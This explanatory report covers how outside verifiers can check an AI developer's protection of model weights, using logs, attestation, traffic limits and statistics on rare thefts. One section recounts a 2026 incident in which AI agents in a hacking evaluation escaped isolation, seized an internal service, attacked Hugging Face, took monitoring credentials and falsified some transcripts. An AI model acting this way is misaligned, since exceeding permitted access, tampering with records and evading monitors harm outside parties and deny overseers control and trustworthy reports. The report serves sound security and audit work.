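The verifier has to rely on the storage system to report its settings correctly and on the developer to run the check on every system that holds readable weights. If nobody adds a new cluster to the list of systems to check, it will never set off an alarm. The control can also fail even when the setting is right, for example if a software fault lets some requests skip approval. Random weekly attempts to copy a marked file with only one approval would help reveal such a fault.

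After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began adding automated tests of whether its controls work as intended. It argues that a company can't establish security once and assume that it lasts, because several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. OpenAI runs these tests itself, so an outsider should rely on the results only if OpenAI shares them unedited and includes the failures.

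Every night, the hypothetical developer could also rerun the program that matches each session with its approval. The program would have about 27 new sessions to check each time.

### Logs that reveal deletions

A tamper-evident log usually relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry so far.

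The example below replaces the hash function with a rule simple enough to check by hand. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's time as a number, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, session opens | 0 × 7 + 900 = 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 09:40, colleague approves a copy | 900 × 7 + 940 = 7,240 | 240 |
| 3 | 10:15, engineer copies weights | 240 × 7 + 1,015 = 2,695 | 695 |
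| 4 | 11:30, session closes | 695 × 7 + 1,130 = 5,995 | 995 |

Suppose an administrator deletes entry 3. Anyone who recalculates the last fingerprint from entry 2 gets 810 (240 × 7 + 1,130 = 2,810), which doesn't match the recorded 995. But an administrator who can rewrite the log can change 995 to 810, and the three remaining entries will then be consistent. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because no later fingerprint depends on it.

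An outside copy prevents both tricks. If the verifier received the fingerprint 995 at noon, a log that ends in 810 cannot be the original. The verifier needs only the latest fingerprint, which with a real hash function reveals almost nothing about the log's contents. If the developer sent one every hour, an insider would have at most an hour to rewrite new entries unnoticed. (A forger could easily invent a false entry that fits the simple rule above, but real hash functions make this impracticable.)

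The verifier still has to trust the software that writes the log, because the chain doesn't reveal events that the software never recorded or entries that were false when written. False entries are a concern with AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a verifier should get its logs from a system that the people and agents under observation cannot control.

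### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, the verifier relies on a chip, not an administrator, to report which software a machine is running. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software, which means that it calculates a fingerprint of each component before the component runs.
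3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the measurement together with that number. This stops anyone from passing off last month's answer as today's.
4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with an approved value, which someone calculated in advance from software they had reviewed.

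The storage system can make the same comparison and withhold the decryption key if the measurement doesn't match. Attestation then restricts access and also provides evidence, since each release of the key leaves a signed record of the software that received the weights.

A match shows which software is running, but not whether that software is secure. If an approved program has a flaw that lets users export files, a thief can take the weights while every attestation still matches. The verifier also needs to check the approved values. A developer that updated its software weekly would have 52 of them in a year, and the verifier would have to find out who reviewed each version. Attestation also provides no information about a machine that nobody queries, such as an unlisted server with a copy of the weights.

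The verifier must also trust the hardware. Someone with physical access might extract the signing key or read data while the chip is using it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could build a back door into a chip during manufacturing and bypass every other protection.

Current AI chips don't guard against physical attacks or combined operations, and the SL5 draft also identifies a weakness in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They rely on a protected area of the machine's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to enforce these protections itself, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not rely on the main processor for security. Developers could instead run only operations they have checked for leaks,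 individually and in combination. This wouldn't require chip makers' help but could make the developers' software more complex. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer can't close these gaps before its next audit.

The draft also tells developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the rest of the machine cannot read the chip's memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. As with access sessions, a sample can reveal a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. If an attacker had tampered with ten chips in a delivery of 20,000, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 97% of the time.

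Industry and government experts also regard much of this technology as unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 of them which areas of AI security most needed work. Hardware protection for weights and code in use ranked fourth in importance, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

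### Limits on outgoing data

A physical limit on outgoing traffic provides evidence that is easier to interpret. The time needed to copy weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The hypothetical developer's 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

| Limit in megabits per second | Full model, 2 terabytes | Model compressed to a quarter of its size |
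|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1,000 | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

The right limit on traffic depends on how often the verifier checks it. If the verifier reads the counter every 30 days, sending out even a compressed copy should take more than 30 days, which means a limit of at most about 1.5 megabits per second. Daily readings would allow about 46 megabits per second. More frequent checks let the developer send more legitimate data without giving a thief time to finish between readings.

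A traffic reading exposes a theft only if someone can distinguish the stolen data from normal traffic. If legitimate work used four-fifths of the limit, a thief could use the remaining fifth. Copying the data would take five times as long as it would using the whole limit, but total traffic would never exceed the limit. The developer therefore needs to explain what the legitimate traffic was, and the verifier should compare that explanation with other records.

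The hardware limit on outbound traffic in the SL5 draft works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues require other controls where they are not. The verifier has to trust the device that enforces the limit, the people who can change it, and the developer's assurance that no other cable leads out. The traffic counter cannot detect a disk that someone carries out of the building. A limit designed for weights would also let through a short training recipe or the commands needed to attack another company.

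### FedRAMP's continuous monitoring

The US government's FedRAMP programme for cloud services has combined regular automated evidence with outside assessment for more than a decade. Under its established rules, cloud providers scan their systems for known vulnerabilities at least monthly. They give the results to the agencies that use their services, along with an updated inventory and a list of unresolved weaknesses. Providers have 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low-risk one. Once a year, an accredited outside assessor tests a selection of controls and tries to break into the system.

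The monthly reports let agencies see a backlog of weaknesses as it grows. However, each provider runs its own scans, which find only known flaws on the machines they cover. Such scans would not have found the previously unknown vulnerabilities that OpenAI's agents used in July.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a reform called 20x. Providers had been writing hundreds of pages about their controls, and these descriptions went out of date. Under 20x, they instead show that they meet "key security indicators", as far as possible through automated checks with machine-readable results. The pilot rules for moderate-risk systems called for automated checks at least every three days, and manual checks at least every three months for anything a machine can't test. FedRAMP also moved towards letting providers notify agencies of significant changes instead of getting approval in advance.

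AI developers could adopt the regular reports in a standard format. Replacing approval of changes with notice suits them less well, because a cloud provider can usually reverse a faulty change, but a developer cannot recover weights that someone copied while the fault existed. The invented developer should therefore have the verifier test any new location for its weights before moving them there.

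### When to test again

Some changes make existing evidence unreliable, even if the verifier collected it recently. The contract should list these changes and what the verifier will test after each one.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre | The staff, locks and network are the ones the verifier examined | Staff list, control of keys, outgoing limit, an attempted copy | Before any weights arrive |
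| New model | The inventory and access list are complete, and the traffic limit is low enough | Inventory entry, eligible people, copying time | Before the first checkpoint that needs protection |
| Permission redesign | People have only the access they need | Personnel, permission and session lists; a copy with one approval | On the day of the change |
| Security incident | The controls and the evidence about them are intact | The route used, close variations of it, and the monitoring tools | Before affected systems restart |

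A new model can weaken a control even if nobody changes the control's settings. If the new model is half the size of the old one, a rate limit that made copying the old model take 185 days would make copying the new one take about 93.

The NIST control that the SL5 draft adopts calls for an assessment before every modification or update. An outsider could not do this for a developer that changes its software daily. A more practical rule would limit outside retesting to changes that affect who can read the weights, where they are stored or how they can leave the developer's systems, and use automated checks for the rest.

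A developer might not want to report a change that would trigger an expensive test. Evidence collected automatically makes the verifier less dependent on the developer's reports. For example, an unfamiliar attestation measurement or a request for decryption keys from a new machine would alert the verifier to a change.

### Late detection in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began in an environment that OpenAI was using to test its models' hacking skills and had meant to isolate from the internet. The sequence below comes from the two companies' own reports, with times in UTC.

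| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gain forbidden internet access; around this time an internal OpenAI team notices instances of it |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume after repairs |
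| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems; the intrusion continues until 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, without knowing which model powers them |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert; staff start stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
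| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' involvement and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI therefore identified its agents' role and notified Hugging Face 12 days after the July escape and 55 days after the first forbidden access in May. Separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert that OpenAI received on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had left that infrastructure alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer.

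Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to sort through its security data and found the attack by correlating the resulting signals. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

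Neither company could identify the source from its own findings alone. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Outsiders can corroborate only part of this sequence. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, which supports the dates of the attack. The evidence for the missed warnings inside OpenAI comes from the company's own account. METR and Redwood investigated mainly the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's report or its response. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate its findings (OpenAI, 2026). But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so legal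 privilege might prevent a verifier from seeing some of its work.

Outside evidence could have helped most before the attack began. If OpenAI had claimed that no hacking evaluation could reach the internet, and had sent a verifier a daily list of connections to unapproved destinations, a single entry in May would have disproved the claim. This would have worked only if the equipment producing the list sat at the outer edge of the network and covered every route out.

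A verifier who received every serious alert could also have questioned the decision of 27 June. Responders had already traced the activity to an evaluation, so faster detection would have helped only if someone had also decided to stop the evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July. An outsider might have missed it too, but would have had less reason to keep the evaluation running.

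An independent retest before 7 July might have prevented the attack, but only if it was thorough. After the repairs, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so a tester who only repeated the old route could have reported that the repairs worked. Agents were back on the internet about 35 hours after those attempts.

Even after the attack was over, confidentially exchanging technical evidence could have brought earlier notice. If the companies had compared server names and stolen credentials when OpenAI made contact on 17 July, they might have found the match three days sooner, provided Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server's name. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance.

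OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring of agents' reasoning detects concerning activity. If the teams paged can't conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

A verifier can test the new procedure by comparing the times of every alert, page and pause over several months. It can also insert harmless test cases on random days and measure the response. The results should go straight to a system outside the developer's control, because on 19 July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

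## What samples and clean records say about rare catastrophes

Daily checks can show that the invented developer's controls worked almost every time. But customers and regulators usually want to know how likely it is that someone will steal the weights next year. They cannot infer this from a low rate of control failures, and a history without any known theft is much weaker evidence than they might expect.

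### Control failures and thefts

Suppose an examiner checks 200 random access sessions, finds that all had approval, and concludes that at most 1.5% of the year's sessions lacked it. This limit applies to missing approvals, not to the chance of theft. The number of thefts in a year depends on how many people seriously try to steal the weights and what share of them succeed, and the sample measures neither. A thief may have a valid approval, and engineers who forget to ask for one usually aren't trying to steal anything.

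A developer with more deviations can have safer weights. For example, careless engineers at one company might leave 150 of 10,000 sessions without approval, but no session can send files out of the network. A rival might have approval for all 10,000 sessions, but a flaw in its storage software lets an outsider copy the weights without opening a session.

Deviations still matter, because each lapse gives a thief an opportunity and because people who ignore an easy rule may ignore harder ones. But an examiner can't estimate a theft rate from a deviation rate without knowing how many thieves were waiting for a lapse and how often a lapse would have given them everything else they needed.

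Jacob Krell, the security practitioner who doubted that six people could audit an AI company, told Global Security Mag that auditors of large organisations find real problems where they have time to look, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Checking every record removes sampling error when auditors are looking for deviations. It does not help in the same way with theft, because the records may not include any session in which a capable thief tested the controls.

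### Counting years without a theft

The developer could argue from its history instead: nobody has stolen the weights so far, so theft must be unlikely. To see how far this argument goes, suppose that thefts happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of no theft in T years is then e^(−λT). As with clean samples, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

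e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

| Years without a theft | Upper limit on thefts a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Three clean years therefore can't rule out a rate of about one theft a year. Few people would think the true rate was that high, but a developer would need about 3,000 years without a theft to show, from its clean record alone, that the rate was below one theft per thousand years.

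A different method gives a more favorable number but leads to the same conclusion. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if someone with no prior knowledge of a system has watched it run without failure for a time T, they should give it a T/(T + t) chance of lasting a further time t. A system that has run for three years without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another three. Applied to theft, three years without one would leave a one-in-four chance of a theft in the fourth. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take 999 years without a theft.

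Both calculations assume that the developer would know about every theft. If only a share q of thefts would come to light, known thefts happen at a rate of qλ, and the clean record limits only that rate:

qλ ≤ 3/T, so λ ≤ 3/(qT)

If a developer discovers no thefts in three years, the upper limit on the theft rate, at 95% confidence, is two a year if half of all thefts would be discovered and ten a year if only a tenth would. At the lower discovery rate, it would take 30,000 years without a discovered theft to support a claim that the chance of theft is at most one in a thousand a year.

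Nobody can measure q directly, because hidden thefts can't be counted. It must also vary with the thief. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could easily recognise its own model if the thief offered it through an online service. For example, the developer could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspect service. The developer couldn't run such a test if an intelligence service used the model only in its own buildings. Three clean years are therefore better evidence about thieves who want customers than about the state groups that worry developers most.

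Delayed detection has a similar effect. If a theft of weights took about 14 months to surface, as the SolarWinds intrusion did, a clean record of 36 months would cover only the first 22, and the upper limit on the theft rate would rise from one a year to about 1.6.

### Attackers choose where and when

Thieves look for the weakest place and the best moment, but the formula treats thefts as random events, like accidents. Random samples suit such events. The developer's two-person rule was off for nine days in August, so someone who picked a day of the year at random would have had a 2.5% chance of finding it off, but an administrator who knew about the move to new hardware could have waited for it.

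Suppose that 200 machines can read the weights and one of them has an unrepaired flaw. An examiner who tests 20 machines at random has a 10% chance of testing the faulty one, but an attacker who can scan all 200 will find it. Although 99.5% of the machines are sound, the attacker needs only one faulty machine. The examiner should therefore scan every machine for known flaws and have skilled testers look for unknown ones. Random samples are still useful for estimating how common ordinary carelessness is.

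Normal operation is also a poor guide to rare software faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Years of use would almost certainly not reveal such a fault, but an attacker who found it by reading the code could trigger it the same day.

### Old years count for less

Conditions also change. Suppose the rate of theft doubles every year as models become more valuable and attackers' tools improve. If this year's rate is λ, last year's was half that and the year before's was a quarter. The expected number of thefts over three years is then 1.75λ rather than 3λ, so three clean years only limit this year's rate to 3/1.75, or about 1.7 thefts per year.

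A longer record barely helps. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so even an endless clean history could not bring the limit below 1.5 thefts a year. The doubling is assumed for easy arithmetic. With slower growth, older years would count for more, but as long as the rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, no clean history can bring the limit below some level above zero.

The developer's security has probably improved too, but then its record from earlier years covers controls that are no longer in use, and it needs evidence that the new ones are better. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software repairs, which can introduce new faults of any severity. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time. The invented developer's new approval software had run for 134 days by the end of December. That clean period alone gives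 an upper limit of about eight thefts a year.

### Why pooling developers' records misleads

Six developers with three clean years each have 18 developer-years between them. The formula then gives each developer a limit of one theft every six years, which looks much better than one a year.

However, that limit applies to the average across the six developers. The same record would be consistent with a rate of one theft a year across the group, and all of that risk could be at the one developer with poor security. In that case, pooling the records would not help that developer's customers judge their risk.

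The records may also be clean for a shared reason. AI developers buy from the same few chip makers and cloud companies. If all six used storage software with the same undiscovered flaw, 18 developer-years of clean records would provide little more evidence than three, and an attacker who found the flaw might steal from all six within a month. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between a program's failures could lead to "seriously misplaced confidence". Ignoring correlation between companies can mislead in the same way.

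Another reason past success with similar systems is a weak argument is that there are so few of them. If a security method has succeeded in all of n independent cases and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 7/8 after six successes. They think even this is probably optimistic, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

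RAND counted one or two leaks, so the industry's record is not clean. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for a pool with one theft and 6.3 for a pool with two.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often defend the weights with several layers, reasoning that a thief would have to get past all of them. Suppose the two-person rule and the limit on outgoing traffic would each fail against 1% of serious attempts. If the failures are independent, both would fail against 1% of 1%, or one attempt in 10,000.

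Now suppose that in 0.1% of attempts the attacker has taken over an administrator account that can switch off both layers. Both then fail in about 0.11% of attempts (0.1% from the takeover plus 0.01% from independent failures), eleven times as often as before. If the same account also controlled a third layer with its own 1% failure rate, all three would still fail in just over 0.1% of attempts instead of one in a million. Splitting up the account's powers would reduce failures far more than adding the third layer.

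An examiner who is told that a theft would require three separate safeguards to fail should therefore ask whether those safeguards share anything, such as an administrator, a login system, a supplier or a building. The answer matters more than the exact failure rate of each safeguard, and it is easier to find out.

### What safety engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into these limits long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so someone testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten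 the wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be very weak evidence of the true rate.

They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before it was reliable enough, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

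The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

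Testing also cannot establish that very reliable versions are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, a joint failure would be extremely rare. Suppose that a common weakness causes one every ten million hours. There would be about a 92% chance of no joint failure during a 100-year test. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would believe the system to be over 300 times as reliable as it was.

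Littlewood and Strigini add that even teams that never communicate produce versions that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Similarly, an attacker skilled enough to get past one security layer is more likely than most to get past the next.

Their broader conclusion is that better statistics can't solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse. That view has lasted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, still call it "often infeasible".

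A target of one theft in a thousand years for an AI developer is more than 100 times less demanding than aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. But an aircraft type may have a fleet of 1,000, which gathers experience quickly, while six AI developers would need 500 years to gather 3,000 developer-years, even if pooling their records were sound. Thieves can also study a developer's safeguards and adapt to them, which software faults in an aircraft can't do.

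### Starting from what the examiner can defend

Bayesian inference can partly solve this problem. The examiner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities expressing what the examiner believes before seeing the record, and then updates it. A clean record then adds to any existing reasons for thinking the defences sound. However, the conclusion may come almost entirely from the prior. In one example, Littlewood and Strigini found that an assessor who wanted to claim a typical life of a million hours after a test of only a thousand hours would essentially have to believe the claim at the start.

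Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. The examiner states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could produce. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) applies this method to software that may contain a dangerous fault. The calculation needs only the examiner's confidence that no such fault exists and the length of the clean record.

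Suppose an examiner is 90% confident that the invented developer's defences leave no route open to the attackers named in its claim. If a route is open, the examiner assumes nothing about how often a thief would succeed. The developer has had three clean years. The table shows how likely a theft is in the fourth year for three possible rates of success.

| Thefts a year, if a route exists | Chance of three clean years | Remaining probability that a route exists | Chance of theft next year, if it does | Overall chance of theft next year |
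|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 9.7% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 4.3% | 26% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 95% | 0.001% |

For the middle row, the probability that a route exists and stays unused for three years is 10% × 41%, or 4.1%. Adding the 90% probability that no route exists gives a 94.1% probability of a clean record. The probability that a route exists given a clean record is therefore 4.1/94.1, or about 4.3%. Multiplying this by the 26% annual chance that an existing route is used gives a 1.1% chance of use in the next year.

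The overall chance of theft next year is highest when the theft rate is moderate, because three clean years would have all but ruled the route out if thefts were frequent, and a theft next year would be unlikely anyway if they were very rare. A search over all possible rates puts the worst case very close to 0.3, so the examiner can say that the chance of theft next year is at most about 1.1%, whatever the true rate. That figure becomes 7.7% with a starting confidence of 50%, and 0.11% with 99%.

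The clean record lets the examiner give a stronger guarantee. Without it, the examiner who was 90% confident could only have guaranteed that the chance of theft was at most 10%. But to claim a chance of one in a thousand for a single year, the examiner must still be slightly more than 99% confident before looking at the record. The guarantee also weakens over longer periods. Over the next 30 years, the worst-case chance of theft is about 7%, close to the examiner's original 10% doubt.

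The argument depends on what justifies the 90% confidence that no route exists. Strigini and Povyakalo have in mind simple products that someone has verified in detail, from makers with a good record on similar products. They also point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. That level of confidence would be hard to defend for an entire AI company, which is much more complex, but it might be defensible for one small component, such as a device that limits outgoing traffic.

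If a theft occurs, the examiner can no longer believe that no route exists, and the simple version of the calculation then gives no assurance about next year, however long the clean record was. Salako and Muhammad show that the examiner can avoid this only by committing to more detailed beliefs at the outset. They also show that, to support one claim about future reliability, an ordinary Bayesian analysis needed 4,602 uses without a failure and a conservative one needed 46,861.

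Poor records can undermine even this much caution. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examined logs that recorded when a vehicle's software had failed but not how, and found that even conservative use of such data could lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions. An AI developer might have a similar problem if its incident log listed intrusions without establishing whether the intruder opened the model weights or only less sensitive data, such as a calendar.

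### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than thefts, so an examiner can count them. Suppose someone obtains a login that could give access to the model's weights 12 times a year, and other security controls stop them every time. Over three years, there would be 36 near misses and no theft.

Merely counting near misses does not lower the upper limit on the theft rate. With 36 near misses and no theft in three years, the upper limit on the chance that a near miss becomes a theft is about 8%. Multiplying that by 12 near misses a year gives an upper limit of about one theft a year. Three clean years give the same limit without the near-miss data, because the number of near misses cancels out of the calculation.

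Near misses start to help when the examiner tests the remaining layers more often than real intruders do. If a testing team started from a stolen login 300 times, with varied methods, and failed every time, the upper limit on its success rate would be about 1%. The estimate would fall to 0.12 thefts a year, or one in about eight years. That estimate depends on the testers being as good as real thieves, and on every theft beginning with the kind of near miss that the developer counts, so it would not cover a technician who walked out of a data centre with a disk.

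Self-driving car researchers use near misses in a similar way. *CUBICS* (2026) describes methods that turn tests, field data and near misses into explicit levels of confidence, because proving safety against rare catastrophes by driving alone would take an impractical number of miles.

Each near miss is also a chance to repair something, such as the agents' forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer should therefore never reward staff for reporting few near misses, because staff would soon report fewer of those that occur.

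### Physical limits and security cases

The best evidence for a claim about a rare event is an argument that doesn't depend on how often the event has happened before. For example, a transfer limit of 1 megabit per second makes copying the weights take months, however clever the thief is.

The limit's protection still depends on assumptions about compression, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines, and about other ways out of the building, such as a second cable. Littlewood and Strigini describe handling such doubts cautiously, by estimating the probability that an assumption holds and treating the system as failing whenever it doesn't. An examiner who was 95% sure that there was no second cable would then allow a 5% chance that the limit offered no protection. Because this doubt is about cables rather than thieves, an inspector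 can reduce it by checking the building for other cables.

A security case is a structured document that organises many arguments of this kind. It starts from a main claim, such as "no criminal group could have copied the weights this year", divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, which also requires the writer to address "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might be wrong, explicitly. In a security case for the traffic limit, the second cable would be a defeater, so the case would have to include evidence against it.

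To write the case, the developer has to show how a good approval record is supposed to prevent a theft. Writing it also shows how small doubts add up. RAND's framework for its third security level covers 31 attack routes. If the developer were 99% confident of having closed each one, and the doubts were independent, it would be about 73% confident of having closed all 31. The figure could be anywhere from 69% to 99%, depending on how the doubts overlap.

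Those figures cover only the routes on the list, so a security case is weaker if the list is incomplete. The people who write the case have usually built the defences too, so the examiner should ask someone else, such as the testing team, to search for a missing route before accepting the main claim.

### Combining evidence and asking experts

Examiners can combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose an examiner starts with even odds that the defences are strong rather than weak. Suppose also that, if the defences are strong, a clean examination of the records is three times as likely, an attack exercise in which the attackers fail is twice as likely, and a clean history is one and a half times as likely. If the examiner finds all three, multiplying these ratios gives odds of nine to one, or 90% confidence, that the defences are strong.

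That multiplication is valid only if the three kinds of evidence would not mislead for the same reason. If all three would have missed the same flaw in the storage software, the exercise and the history add little to the records, and the odds stay closer to three to one, or 75%. An examiner gains most by combining checks that would miss different problems, such as inspecting the cables in a building and running a program that matches approvals to sessions. Even then, Littlewood and Strigini expect the gain to be real but not dramatic.

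Some necessary numbers, such as how many states are trying to steal the weights, can come only from people's judgement. Examiners can interview experts separately, ask for probabilities with reasons, and test each expert on questions with known answers. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied what follows when an expert gives both a failure probability and a level of confidence in it.

Suppose an expert is 95% confident that the chance of theft next year is no more than 0.1%. That leaves a 5% chance that the estimate is too low, and in the worst case theft would then be certain. The overall chance could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, nearly all of it due to the expert's doubt. To support an overall chance of one in a thousand, the expert would have to be at least 99.9% confident, and few people can tell 99.9% confidence from 99%. Security experts seldom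 learn whether they were right, so nobody can easily check their calibration.

### Making a theft less harmful

A developer can also try to reduce how much certainty it needs. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around a computer so that safety doesn't depend on the computer being almost perfect. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that barred plant designers from assuming that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, starts from the same difficulty, that testing cannot show failure rates low enough for systems such as aircraft controls.

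For model weights, the equivalent is to make a stolen copy less dangerous. Cutting the expected harm from a theft by 90% reduces the overall risk as much as making theft ten times less likely, and checking whether it worked doesn't take centuries. A developer could train the model without material on how to make pathogens, or confine the most dangerous abilities to a separate model that fewer people can access.

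This approach works only if a thief can't easily restore what the developer left out. Refusals that developers add in training don't meet this condition, because a thief can remove them with a little more training. To test whether missing knowledge is harder to restore, an examiner can give a skilled team a copy of the model in a secure room and the budget a thief might have. If the team restores the ability in a week, the developer can't claim that leaving it out reduces the harm.

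The developer can also prepare for the days after a theft. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use its own copy to look for flaws in widely used programs and help their makers fix them before the thief attacks. An examiner can test this plan with a drill that measures the time from the first alert to the first warning. But the plan starts only when someone notices the theft, so if nine in ten thefts stayed hidden, even a perfect plan would help with only one in ten.

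## Writing the report and judging whether to rely on it

By the end of an examination, the verifier knows far more about the hypothetical developer than any customer, insurer or regulator will, because they have only the written report. The report needs enough detail for them to see what the verifier checked and to notice later when a finding no longer applies.

### What a usable report contains

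The table lists the entries that readers need, filled in with invented results for the developer.

| Entry | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Six claims about one person acting alone | Assuming that they cover two employees who collude |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December; new approval software from 20 August | Assuming that one control ran all year |
| Systems left out | Outside data centres; documents on training methods | Assuming that the weights stayed protected after a transfer |
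| Access refused | Lawyers' notes on a suspected intrusion; the developer supplied dates and logs instead | Assuming that the examiner saw everything |
| Populations | 10,000 sessions, matched to the storage system's decryption record; 52 reviews; 4 transfers | Trusting a list that only the developer checked |
| Tests | Program compared every session with its approval; an engineer judged 60 random requests | Mistaking an interview for a test |
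| Deviations | Two-person rule off from 11 to 19 August; about 250 sessions affected | Assuming that the gap was trivial or never happened |
| Repairs | New software refused a copy with one approval in October; new process for contractors who leave not yet tested | Treating a promised repair as a working one |
| Assumptions | No administrator can edit the list of approvers alone | Relying on a finding after its basis has gone |
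| Events that end a finding | New storage system, new approval software, theft of an approver's login | Using last year's result for this year's systems |

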